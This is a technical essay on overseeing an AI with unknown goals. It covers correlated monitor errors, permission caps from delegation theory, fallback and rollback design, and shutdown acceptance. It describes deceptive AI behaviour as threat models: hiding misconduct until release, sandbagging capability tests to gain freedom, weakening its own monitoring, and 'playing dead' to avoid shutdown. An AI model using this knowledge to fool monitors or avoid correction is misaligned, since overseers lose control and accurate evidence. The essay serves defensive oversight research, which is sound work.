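A second monitor reduces misses less when it tends to miss the same misconduct as the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of misconduct and their misses are independent, 1% gets past both. If the correlation between their misses is 0.77, about 7.9% gets past both, so the second monitor adds very little.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is a different task from monitoring, and newer models may differ, so an overseer should measure how much its monitors' errors overlap on known examples of misconduct instead of assuming that monitors from different developers are independent.

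*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) states that a second monitor helps only if it can tell apart at least two situations that the existing monitors cannot. Asking the AI to explain its reasoning in text it already controls adds no independent evidence. A log the AI cannot write to does add such evidence, as does a probe of its internal activations to the extent that the AI cannot shape them. This matters because some deployed agents have weakened their own monitoring.

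Some misconduct is invisible in any single record. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) points out that checking whether an AI behaves differently when it believes someone is watching requires comparing two runs. Monitors that had to imagine the second run did no better than chance. They performed well only when they had both a real second run and an explicit rule for comparing the two. An overseer worried about C therefore needs to run the same task with and without signs of observation. The comparison is uninformative if the AI recognises both runs as tests.

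A monitor's miss rate can also depend on which hypothesis is true. Suppose monitor X detects 90% of violations under B but only 5% under C, while monitor Y detects 50% and 40%. If nine in ten known cases are the kind expected under B and the rest are the kind expected under C, then in a test on those cases X would detect 81.5% on average and Y only 49%. But if C is true, checking every task with X detects 5% of violations, while checking just 40% of tasks with Y detects 16%. Using both monitors on every task would detect 95% under B and 43% under C, if their misses are independent under each hypothesis.

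The difference also affects what the overseer can learn from a lack of alarms. If the AI misbehaved ten times in a month, X would almost certainly raise an alarm under B, but would have about a 60% chance of raising none under C. A month without alarms is therefore strong evidence against B but weak evidence against C, so the overseer needs a separate detection rate for each hypothesis before relaxing any safeguard based on the monitor's record.

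## Permissions: how much freedom to give an AI of unknown bias

Permissions limit what an AI can choose to do, whereas most monitoring catches misconduct after the AI has chosen. Economists have studied similar limits since Bengt Holmström's work on delegation in the 1970s. In a typical case, a local manager knows better than headquarters how much to invest but wants to invest too much, so headquarters decides which amounts to allow.

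### A cap for a known bias

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this theory to AI. The right action depends on a state θ, which the AI sees but the overseer does not, even afterwards. For example, θ could be the amount worth spending on a task, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every amount equally likely. If the AI takes action a, the overseer loses (a − θ)². The AI acts as if its loss were (a − θ − b)², so it prefers to overshoot by b, its bias. The overseer can fix the permission set. With a cap of ā, the AI takes θ + b or ā, whichever is lower.

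When the cap is at least as high as the bias, the overseer's expected loss is

āb² + (1 − ā)³/3 − 2b³/3.

A looser cap lets the AI respond to high states but also lets it overshoot more often. The two effects balance at ā = 1 − b, which is the best cap for biases up to 1/2. For a bias of 0.4, the best cap is 0.6, which reduces the loss from 0.16 to about 0.075. For biases above 1/2, the best cap is 1/2. The AI then chooses 1/2 in every state, so the loss is 1/12 (about 0.083), the same as if the overseer always chose 1/2 without consulting the AI.

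### A cap for an uncertain bias

Each possible bias is a hypothesis about the AI's goals. Bergemann and colleagues show that an overseer who can put probabilities on these hypotheses should set the cap at

ā = 1 − √E[b²],

where E[b²] is the mean squared bias. Squaring gives large biases extra influence. The formula requires that no possible bias be higher than the resulting cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.8, for instance, the formula gives a cap of 0.43, but the best cap is about 0.58. The more biased AI would take the capped action in every state, and lowering a fixed action below 1/2 only makes it worse.

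An overseer who has no probabilities for the AI's bias, b, can use the same loss function to find the maximin cap, which is the cap with the smallest worst-case loss. For any cap, the loss rises with b until b reaches the cap, then stays constant. The worst case is therefore the largest possible bias, B, however unlikely it is. The maximin cap is 1 − B if B is at most 1/2, and 1/2 otherwise.

Suppose the bias is 0.1 or 0.4 with equal odds.

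| Rule | Cap | Loss if b = 0.1 | Loss if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full freedom | None | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Expected value | 0.71 | 0.015 | 0.079 |
| Minimax regret over caps | 0.72 | 0.014 | 0.080 |
| Maximin | 0.60 | 0.027 | 0.075 |

The maximin cap lowers the larger loss by about 0.004 and raises the smaller one by 0.012, compared with the expected-value cap. If the probability of the larger bias were 1%, the expected-value cap would rise to 0.89, while the maximin cap would stay at 0.60.

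Maximin is still much less drastic here than in the invented example with A, B and C, where it ruled out deployment. An overseer who knows only that the bias is upward can set the cap at 1/2. The expected loss is then at most 0.083, which is the expected loss without the AI, and only 0.042 if the AI is unbiased. This result depends on the assumption that the AI can do harm only by choosing too high a number, which a cap can prevent.

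The overseer could also offer several caps and let the AI pick one by reporting its bias. But the AI can misreport, and a more biased AI would choose a looser cap when the overseer would want it to have a tighter one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, under the same condition as before, a single cap does at least as well as any menu of permission sets. Zhou (2025) gives more general conditions under which a rule that doesn't depend on the agent's unknown preferences is robustly optimal, including in some problems where the agent controls several quantities.

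### When capability tests help

An AI can fail a capability test on purpose, but it can't pass one that is beyond its ability, so it can't completely fake the evidence these tests provide. Bergemann and colleagues model this by giving each AI an ability c, the highest action it can take, and a bias b(c) that depends on its ability in a way the overseer knows. If the overseer could observe c, the best limit would be the lower of c and 1 − b(c).

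If more capable systems are less biased, this limit rises with ability. An AI that underperformed would get a tighter limit, so it has no reason to underperform, and the overseer does as well as if they could observe the AI's ability.

In one of their examples, bias rises with ability instead, as b = 0.4c − 0.1. An AI with ability 1 has a bias of 0.3 and should have a cap of 0.7. An AI with ability 0.75 has a bias of only 0.2 and needs no cap, since it can't go above 0.75. If the overseer set caps this way, the abler AI would gain by pretending to have an ability of 0.75. The overseer can prevent this only by never lowering the cap as the test score rises. The best such rule does no better than one common cap, so the test is useless for setting permissions. If abilities were evenly spread up to 1, the common cap would be about 0.75.

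Bias might also rise and then fall with ability. In that case, the best rule sets the same cap on freedom for a range of systems with middling ability and relaxes it for systems that prove they are very able.

The overseer therefore has to know how bias changes with ability before using test scores to set permissions, and a capability test can't measure that. Many developers' safety policies require stricter safeguards for more capable systems, which gives an AI that wants freedom a reason to underperform. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models underperformed after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A high score still proves ability, but a low score is weak evidence of inability if it would give the AI more freedom.

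### What a clearer picture of the bias is worth

Bergemann and colleagues also ask whether it is better to reduce an AI's average bias or to make its bias more predictable. They call predictability "interpretability" and measure it by the variance of the overseer's beliefs about b. For symmetric uncertainty, a small reduction in variance lowers the loss if the best cap is more than twice the average bias, and raises it if the cap is less than that. They also show that predictability is more valuable when the average bias is lower. A better-aligned AI gets a looser cap, so it has more freedom to misuse if its bias turns out to be high. A badly aligned AI has a tight cap that already blocks most of the harm from a high bias, while the chance that its bias is low only helps the overseer.

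This result applies to choosing between training methods when one produces a more predictable bias. It does not directly give the value of auditing an existing AI, because an audit may show that the bias is above or below average, and the overseer can then adjust the cap. The table compares the two situations, assuming that the two biases in each pair are equally likely and that the overseer always sets the best cap.

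| Possible biases | Loss if uncertain | Loss if bias always equals the average | Average loss if an audit reveals the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 or 0.4 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.065 | 0.056 |

Making the bias predictable gains 0.012 in the first row and does slight harm in the last, as the theory implies. The gain from a perfect audit instead rises from about 0.003 to 0.008. In this model, then, predictable training helps most when the AI is already well aligned, and audits help most when its average bias is high.

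The overseer might let a weaker AI set the permissions if it can detect the stronger AI's bias, perhaps by reading the stronger AI's reasoning. But this monitor may be biased too. Giving it more power makes it better at correcting the stronger AI, but also lets it impose its own bias. Bergemann and colleagues consider a monitor with a bias of 0.1 and a stronger AI whose bias is either 0 or 0.3. By their formulas, if the probability that the stronger AI's bias is 0.3 is below about 9%, the monitor should only be able to approve the stronger AI or replace it with a fixed action. Between 9% and 12%, the monitor should choose the permission set, and above 12% it should control the stronger AI's rewards.

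### A default, a gap and a random range

All these caps assume that the overseer knows how often each state occurs. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, drop this assumption. Their overseer knows only that θ is between 0 and 1 and that the AI's bias is b, and wants the lowest possible loss in the worst state. (They call this loss regret, but they measure it against an overseer who sees the state, which is a stricter benchmark than the best policy under each hypothesis.)

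If the permission set is fixed in advance, the best guarantee is b² or 1/4, whichever is lower. Full freedom guarantees b², and a fixed action of 1/2 guarantees 1/4. A cap of 1 − b is no better than full freedom by this standard, because the AI still overshoots by the full b in low states. More generally, any fixed set that lets the AI respond to the state exposes the overseer to the full bias in some state.

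The overseer can guarantee a lower expected loss by choosing the permission set at random. Suppose b = 1/2. The overseer imposes an action of 1/4 with probability 1/3, and otherwise lets the AI choose any action from 1/2 to 1. The fixed action does well in low states and the free choice does well in high ones, so the worst expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.1875.

The best rule of this kind has three parts:

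- **A default action** that is always available, a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b)).
- **A gap** from a₀ to 2b − a₀, in which the AI may never act.
- **A range of discretion** above the gap, with randomly drawn ends. In some draws there is no such range.

At b = 1/2, the default is about 0.41 and the gap runs up to about 0.59. In the lowest state, the AI's preferred action is 0.5, which is equally far from both edges of the gap, so the AI accepts the default. If the overseer allowed 0.45, the AI would take that instead. In higher states, the AI's preferred action is higher, and the AI leaves the default once that action is past the midpoint of the gap. The worst expected loss is a₀², or about 0.167.

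Suppose the right amount to spend on a task can be anything up to $1,000, and the AI wants to spend $500 more than the right amount. The AI may always spend $408, but never an amount between $408 and $592. He and colleagues describe an equivalent procedure for larger amounts. The overseer first announces a randomly drawn minimum, and the AI decides whether to apply. A lottery then determines whether the AI can choose from a range or must keep to the default. The AI has to see the minimum before applying, because otherwise it would base its decision on an average over all possible minimums.

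Randomisation helps most when b is 1/2, where it reduces the worst loss by a third. The reduction is about 21% at b = 0.4, 2% at b = 0.2, and almost nothing at b = 0.1. An overseer who expects a small bias can therefore skip the lottery. An overseer who uses it has to accept its result even if the AI's request looks reasonable, and has to prevent the AI from reapplying until it wins.

The same rule remains optimal if the overseer knows only an upper bound on the bias and uses that bound as b, even if the bias depends on the state in an unknown way. As with the maximin cap, only the largest possible bias matters, but the bias must still be upward.

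In *Robust Delegation*, Alonso, Gan and Hu find that when one quantity is at stake, the permission set that is best by the max–min criterion is always an interval, with no gap. This seems to differ from the earlier conclusion because they compare fixed sets, and a gap improves the worst case only when combined with a random range. They also find that uncertainty about the agent's preferences can justify more freedom, including actions that the overseer would not choose in any state.

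*Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) extends the analysis to a bias that changes with the state. If the AI is only slightly biased when little spending is needed and more biased when a lot is needed, the overseer can let it do what it wants when the need is low. When the need is moderate, the best rule randomises to restrain the AI, and when the need is highest, it applies the same lottery to every report.

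### Linking several decisions

An overseer who delegates many similar decisions can limit the total of the AI's actions instead of each one. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) studies an overseer who knows how often each state occurs but not what the agent wants. If the agent has a constant bias of unknown size, the rule with the best worst-case payoff for the overseer is a budget, under which the agent may choose any actions that add up to a fixed total.

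A budget works because it cancels the bias. Over N decisions, the AI's total loss is

Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ − b)² = Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ)² − 2bΣ(aᵢ − θᵢ) + Nb².

The AI can't change the second term, because the budget fixes the sum of its actions and the states are given. It can't change the third either. Whatever the value of b, it therefore minimises the first term, which is the overseer's own loss. Frankel calls this property aligned delegation.

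If the states are independent and evenly spread, the budget is N/2, and the AI sees all the states before it decides, the overseer's expected loss is 1/(12N) per decision. With ten decisions, that is about 0.0083 per decision, slightly less than the 0.0087 from the best cap on an AI with a known bias of 0.1. So linking ten decisions helps the overseer slightly more here than knowing that the bias is small.

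Frankel warns that a budget does badly if the agent prefers moderate or extreme actions. For example, a teacher with a fixed class average could still give every student a B. If the agent's bias varies linearly, the overseer should fix the variance of the actions as well as their total. If the overseer knows only that both sides prefer higher actions in higher states, the best rule is to have the agent rank the cases, with the overseer deciding in advance which action each rank will receive.

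McGovern and colleagues find that when the overseer knows the agent's preferences but nothing about the states, the best rule treats each decision separately instead of linking them, provided the decisions are similar in structure and their payoffs add up. In their worst case, every decision has the same state. If the right action is 1 on all ten tasks, a total budget of 5 forces the AI to choose actions averaging 0.5, so the loss is at least 0.25 per task on average. A budget therefore suits routine work with a well-known mix of tasks better than a new kind of work, where the overseer doesn't know what the total should be.

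### An AI that picks the wrong cases

Even a ranking depends on the AI agreeing with the overseer about which cases deserve more. Fudenberg and Liang consider an AI that may want the opposite. In their treatment example from the first section, where 40% of patients benefit, an aligned AI earned a payoff of 0.4 and a misaligned one could reduce it to −0.6. In the 2026 version of their paper, the designer also fixes the share of patients the AI may treat. With a quota of 40%, an aligned AI still earns 0.4, but a misaligned one can reduce the payoff only to −0.4.

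The designer can reduce the risk further by limiting what the AI learns. Suppose the AI's data can identify patients who are certain to benefit but can never show that a patient's chance is below 20%. An aligned AI with a quota of 25% of patients can then treat only those sure to benefit, for a payoff of 0.25. A misaligned AI with the same quota can do no worse than treat people with a 20% chance, for a payoff of −0.15. The possible gain falls by less than half, while the possible loss falls by more than half. Fudenberg and Liang show that this asymmetry is optimal in general. Where treatment usually fails, the designer should never limit evidence of success but may limit evidence of harm. The reverse holds where treatment usually works. A cautious designer should also rely on the AI first in groups with a success rate near 50%, where the designer's own information is least useful.

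### Trust in one kind of decision

How broad a permission should be depends on how many kinds of decision the overseer would trust the AI with. Herrmann and colleagues say that an overseer "values" an AI if, for every possible decision, letting the AI choose is at least as good in expectation as any choice the overseer could make alone. When both have the same goals, this is equivalent to total trust, which means that whenever the overseer learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least t, the overseer expects that too.

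When their goals may differ, the condition is stricter. Suppose the overseer learned exactly what the AI believes and wants. Given that knowledge, whenever the overseer preferred one action to another, the AI would have to prefer it too. If it didn't, there would be some decision on which the overseer would rather not delegate. (The proof assumes a rich enough set of possible actions and an AI that is certain of its own beliefs and goals.)

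For a single kind of decision, the requirement is much weaker. Herrmann and colleagues describe a person who thinks rain is 50% likely and will be offered a bet that costs x and pays 1 if it rains. An adviser with the same goals gives rain a probability of either 60% or 40%, but is underconfident: it always rains when the adviser's probability is 60% and never when it is 40%. Whatever the price, the person should let the adviser decide. At prices between 0.4 and 0.6, the adviser bets only when it will rain, and at other prices the adviser does what the person would have done anyway. Yet the two could still disagree about a particular bet. At a price of 0.9, a person who knew that the adviser's probability was 60% would be sure of rain and take the bet, while the adviser would refuse it.

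An overseer can have good reason to let an AI handle refunds without having reason to let it handle hiring. Success at refunds shows little about whether the AI's preferences match the overseer's elsewhere, so each new kind of decision needs its own evidence.

### Spending, tools and access

Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised, and a single number for bias represents some real permissions much better than others.

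Spending limits fit best because the action is a number, an AI that wants to finish its tasks may well prefer to spend too much, and the overseer can enforce a cap. But an AI could split a large purchase into several small ones, so the limit should apply to total spending over time, as in Frankel's budgets. A cap also does nothing about an AI that spends too little on safety checks, so if the bias could be up to B in either direction, the overseer needs a floor of B as well as a cap of 1 − B. For B = 0.4, the AI may choose only between 0.4 and 0.6.

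Squared loss is also a poor description of irreversible harm. In the model, doubling an error quadruples the loss. If spending above 0.8 could bankrupt the organisation, the cap should be below 0.8 even if the formula gives 0.9.

Tools fit worst because they have no natural order. An AI that can read customer records and an AI that can send email may each be fairly safe, but an AI that can do both can leak the records. The payoff of granting both permissions isn't the sum of their separate payoffs, so McGovern and colleagues' case for separate rules doesn't apply, and the overseer has to judge the whole permission set at once. The number of possible sets grows quickly, to over a thousand for ten tools. In practice, an overseer could list the few combinations that would allow serious harm and make sure no AI has every tool in any of them.

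Deciding what data an AI can access is closer to Fudenberg and Liang's problem than to setting a cap, because the same information can help an aligned AI and a misaligned one. For each item, the overseer should ask whether it is useful for the task and what an AI that wanted to do harm could do with it.

Many permissions concern a choice among separate options, such as which supplier to use. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies an overseer who can ask a better-informed agent for a proposal, inspect options at a cost, or do both. The agent may lie about its proposal, and the overseer knows nothing about the agent's preferences. If one supplier in a hundred is good, inspecting them one by one is expensive, but the overseer can ask the agent for a name and inspect only that supplier. If inspection is very expensive, it may be better to choose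 without inspecting at all. Neither of these two approaches is always close to optimal, but if asking the agent is free, the better one for a given problem always achieves at least a third of the best possible value. This suggests a useful permission for choosing tools or suppliers, under which the AI may propose anything but can act only after someone has inspected the proposal.

Tests would give the wrong estimate of C's bias. C behaves like A until release, so its measured bias would be zero, and the formula would give it full freedom. The overseer has to choose a value for C's bias by judgement, and C may not have a stable bias at all. If its goals could favour any permitted action, the worst-case value is the value of the worst action in the permission set. Herrmann and colleagues note that it can be worth delegating even to an agent that tries to minimise the principal's payoff, if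 the agent's worst option is better for the principal than the principal's own best option. Few useful permission sets meet that standard, but an overseer can get closer to it by removing the most harmful actions first, even when an AI like A would hardly ever use them.

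## Fallbacks: what takes over when trust runs out

An AI's permissions depend on evidence about it, and that evidence can change. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a hypothesis the overseer had almost ruled out starts to predict the AI's behaviour well, a fallback takes over. A robust fallback has an acceptable outcome under every hypothesis still in H, and the overseer can reach that outcome from every state the AI might have got into.

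Stopping an AI in the middle of its work can be much worse than never starting it. In the invented example with A, B and C, not deploying the AI looks like an ideal fallback because it has a value of 0 under all three hypotheses, but that value doesn't cover stopping the AI partway through.

### Working backwards from the bad states

Suppose an AI is moving customer records from an old database to a new one. It copies the records, sends new entries to the new database, deletes the old one, and then checks the new one for errors. The fallback sends new entries back to the old database and then deletes the new one. A state is acceptable if no records are missing.

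Backward reachability finds the states from which this fallback is safe:

1. Start with all acceptable states.
2. Remove any state from which the fallback's next step could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

| When the fallback takes over | Result |
|---|---|
| During copying | The old database carries on as before |
| After the switch, with the old database intact | Entries made since the switch disappear |
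| After deletion of the old database | New entries have nowhere to go |
| After the final check | There is nothing left to undo |

All four of these states contain every record, but only the first and last are recoverable. In the state halfway through the migration, just after the switch, the fallback is two steps from losing data, so the procedure removes that state in its second round.

Between copying the data and the final check, the AI has to pass through a stage where the overseer can't undo its work. An overseer who insisted that every stage be reversible would have to forbid the migration. A better design is to write each new entry to both databases and delete the old database only after the check. The overseer can then undo the migration at any point before the deletion, and has no need to undo it afterwards.

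With several hypotheses, a state has to be recoverable under all of them. A rollback script that the overseer wrote and tested works the same way whatever the AI's goals are. If the AI wrote the script or has to run it, the result depends on those goals, and there may be no recoverable states under C. If switching to the fallback takes ten minutes, every state that the AI could reach in those ten minutes also has to be recoverable.

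### A simple backup controller

Engineers use this idea in aircraft and robots, where they call it runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified controller with a monitor, a switch and a backup controller. In an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system, the backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

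The guarantee doesn't depend on the unverified controller's goal, so it is attractive for an AI whose goals are unknown. However, *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that it holds only if the backup controller and the decision module run correctly in every control cycle. The AI must therefore have no way to alter either. The overseer also needs to know which states are recoverable, which is easier for an aircraft's height and speed than for a company's computer systems.

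The size of the recoverable set limits the AI's freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) enlarges this set for a mobile robot by switching between several backup controllers. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) checks safety while the system runs instead of verifying the backup controller in advance. The paper proves that the system stays safe even if both the main and backup controllers sometimes give unsafe commands, and demonstrates the method on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft.

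An overseer could do something similar for the migration. Before each step, a separate program tests the rollback on a copy of the state that the step would produce. If the rollback passes, the AI may take the step. Otherwise, the overseer runs the last rollback that passed.

The backup should also work differently from the AI. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate systems remain vulnerable to shared design faults, which are common in components that rely on machine learning. An earlier version of the same AI may therefore be a poor backup.

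### Improving on a trusted baseline

A fallback can also be a complete policy with a good record, such as the current safeguards. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy π that maximises

min over P in 𝒫 of [R(π, P) − R(π_B, P)],

where π_B is the baseline policy and 𝒫 the set of kernels. The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If 𝒫 contains the true kernel, that policy does at least as well as the baseline.

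Comparing both policies under the same kernel avoids needless rejections. In one of the paper's examples, both policies pass through an uncertain state worth either −10 or 10, and the new policy earns 1 more than the baseline either way. The standard test rejects the new policy because its worst case (−9) is below the baseline's best case (10), but the formula above accepts it.

The criterion is still strict. In the autonomy example, supervision is already the best policy under B, so no other policy can be a safe improvement on it. Even the seven-period trial fails, because its value under B is 82, compared with 104 for supervision.

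Finding the best policy is NP-hard, and that policy may have to choose actions at random. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximation that treats the baseline's transition probabilities as exactly known. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) objects that if the baseline takes every action some of the time, the approximation amounts to assuming no uncertainty at all.

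Their own method counts how often each state-action pair appears in the data. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability of taking that action. Elsewhere, it takes whichever action looks best in the estimated model. They prove that, with high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline.

The method seems to need far less data in practice than the proof requires. In the 25-state grid, limiting the error term to 0.1 with 95% confidence would take a threshold of tens of millions of observations. In experiments, a threshold of 20 was enough to keep even the average of the worst 1% of runs above the baseline. Ordinary learning often produced disastrous policies because it relied on results seen only once or twice. A standard robust policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never went to the goal.

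As in a robust MDP, the states have to record whether the AI has been released. All the counts for released states then start at zero, so the method keeps the baseline safeguards after release no matter how many tests the AI has passed.

### Asking a human

Where data are scarce, a system can ask a person to act. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that does this:

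1. It keeps a probability for each of many possible models of the world and updates them by Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models until their total probability exceeds β, for example 95%.
3. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value over those models.
4. It draws one world model and one model of a human mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates what the mentor would achieve. If that beats its own worst-case value by a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

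The agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it asks falls to zero. Its safety guarantee covers events that have never happened, even ones that nobody has described. For any such event in a broad class, there is a model that agrees with the true world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can make this model less likely relative to the true one, so an agent with a high enough β keeps it in the set and avoids the event. Like C, the model fits all the evidence so far and predicts disaster later.

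The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(cw),

where w is the true model's starting probability and c is the starting probability of the disaster model divided by w. If w is 10% and c is 1%, then 99% assurance requires β to be 99.999%. The proof also assumes that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the candidates, and the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models.

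*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives bounds on regret and requests for help when the agent has a finite list of hypotheses. The agent periodically draws a hypothesis at random and follows its best policy, but defers to an adviser when it can't establish that an action is safe. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. When the planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on requests for help grows only tenfold, and the bound on average regret per period falls by a factor of ten. These bounds assume that the adviser never makes an irreversible mistake and sometimes takes the best action. In an earlier version, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) called this kind of assumption unrealistic for humans because it presupposes an adviser who can already avoid any catastrophe.

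Asking for help doesn't always become rarer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that in general an algorithm either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can avoid both if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that could be learned if mistakes were harmless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, show that the agent can then also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. Unlike Kosoy's guarantee, theirs allows infinitely many states, but it assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar ones. The bound on average regret can also shrink very slowly. If ten numbers describe each state, halving it takes about four million times as many steps.

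All these agents ask for help because their designers built them to. An overseer can't assume that an AI with unknown goals would ask, and should put the rule for when to ask in a separate gate that decides which of the AI's proposals go to a person. It may also be safer for the person to choose the action than to approve the AI's choice. The mentors in these papers do the choosing, and Cohen and Hutter warn that someone who would never cause a disaster by their own choices might still fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to one.

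### Letting a plausible hypothesis veto an action

A gate can also block actions without calling a person each time. The rule from Bengio and colleagues described earlier could miss C because it assumed that no two hypotheses predict the same data. Their second rule drops that assumption. It ranks the hypotheses by probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and all those ranked above it. It then blocks an action if any of the kept hypotheses puts the action's probability of harm above a chosen limit.

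If α is less than δ times the true hypothesis's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest remaining estimate of harm is never below the true one. This holds even if the data are not independent. If C is true and started at 1%, a δ of 5% requires α to be below 0.05%. After the 500 clean tests, α = 0.04% keeps all three hypotheses. An action that does harm 2% of the time under A and always under C has a risk of about 3% when averaged over the hypotheses, but the new rule blocks it because of C.

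Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated choice among ten actions, in which too high a reward caused an explosion. With a small α, the rule blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With middling values, it performed about as well as averaging, and sometimes worse. The limit also has to reflect the number of actions taken, because twenty-five actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

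The rule also needs a reliable record of harm. Until the record first fails, two hypotheses fit the data equally well: that it shows actual harm, and that it shows only reported harm. If α is small enough, the rule keeps both, and it can block a first act of tampering if either one counts tampering as harm.

### When the designer's instructions run out

Acting cautiously across a set of possibilities can also protect against situations that nobody anticipated. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with a simulated robot. Its designer, thinking only of grass and dirt, writes a reward for reaching a target quickly and staying off grass, but the test map also contains lava. A robot that takes the reward literally drives straight through the lava because the reward doesn't penalise it.

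The robot can instead treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted. This assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the maps they have in mind. Since those maps contained no lava, a designer who hated lava and one who didn't care about it could have written the same reward. The robot therefore allows for both possibilities and plans cautiously, for example by maximising the worst-case reward, so it goes around the lava. In another test, two sensors that used to agree give conflicting readings, and the robot heads for a target that both recognise.

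The uncertainty in this experiment is about what the human intended. The robot is assumed to pursue that intention as its own goal, so the method gives no protection if C is true. An overseer can still apply the same reasoning to their own rules. If a permission doesn't cover a kind of situation that never came up in testing, the omission isn't evidence that the overseer would approve, so the fallback should apply.

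### Graded responses

Shutting the AI down at every alarm would be expensive, so an overseer may want milder responses as well.

| Response | Suitable when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log more | Harm would build up slowly | Does nothing to prevent a single disastrous act |
| Slow the AI down | Reviewers need time to check its work | Delay can itself do harm |
| Revoke tools | The feared harm requires those tools | Can leave a task half finished |
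| Return to an older version | The fault arrived with an update | The older version may have the same goals |
| Shut down | Someone else can take over the work | Other systems may depend on the AI |

The right response depends on which hypotheses the alarm makes more plausible. If the evidence points to B, slower work with more review may be enough. If it points to C, extra logging could record the disaster without preventing it. When an alarm doesn't distinguish between them, the response has to be acceptable under both. Which states are recoverable also depends on the response. For instance, revoking database access during the migration might prevent the rollback.

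### Avoiding constant switching

A fallback with a single trigger can switch on and off repeatedly. Jäger and colleagues mention rapid switching, called chattering, as a drawback of filters that adjust a controller's commands. In AI oversight, each switch interrupts work and may leave it in an awkward state.

Using separate thresholds to revoke and restore permissions makes them switch less often. Suppose a daily suspicion score varies randomly around its average with a standard deviation of 1, and the average equals the trigger. With one threshold, permissions change every two days on average. If the overseer revokes them when the score is more than 1 above the old trigger and restores them when it is more than 1 below, they change about every six days. If restoring them requires three low scores in a row, the average wait for restoration is about 296 days. If the underlying problem goes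 away and the average falls to 2 below the old trigger, that wait drops to about four days.

This rule lets the overseer react quickly to danger and slowly to reassurance. However, an AI like C could behave well only until it regains its permissions, so the overseer should also require an explanation of the original alarm before restoring any important ones.

### When nothing is safe

Sometimes no available action is acceptable under every hypothesis. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

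An overseer could face a similar problem with an AI that runs a factory's cooling system. Suppose continuing is worth 10 under A and −500 under C. Stopping is worth −50 under either hypothesis because nobody can run the system by hand, and the overseer considers any loss above 20 unacceptable. Both options risk an unacceptable loss, so the overseer has to use one of the decision rules from the first section. Under maximin or minimax regret, the overseer should stop. Under expected value, the overseer should stop only if the probability of C is above about 12%.

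If the factory had kept trained operators, the loss from a handover might be only 5. The fallback would then be acceptable under both hypotheses, and it would have the higher expected value once the probability of C rose above about 3%. An overseer should therefore have a workable fallback in place before giving the AI a job that others depend on. Ending the task, as Bengio and colleagues' simulation does when the rule blocks every action, is safe only if the work can stop at that point.

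### Would the AI accept being stopped?

*Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) cites three conditions from Carey and Everitt for an AI that is safe to shut down. The AI must always shut down on request, it must make sure that people issue the request whenever continuing would do more harm than good, and shutting it down must never be harmful. The first two conditions depend on how the AI behaves, while the third depends on both the AI and the fallback.

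*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that uncertainty about what people want can give an AI an incentive to seek supervision. Like the off-switch result in the first section, this gives no reassurance under C.

An overseer might instead rely on the AI having accepted shutdown in tests. Gunter and colleagues prove that this behavior can carry over to a slightly different setting. If every policy within ε of the best possible value shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, then in a similar enough setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average. The exception is a policy that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but allows it to resume. If such a state is available, even a tiny change in the setting can produce a policy that never shuts down. The theorem also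 requires a known reward function for which the AI is nearly optimal, which an overseer choosing between A, B and C doesn't have.

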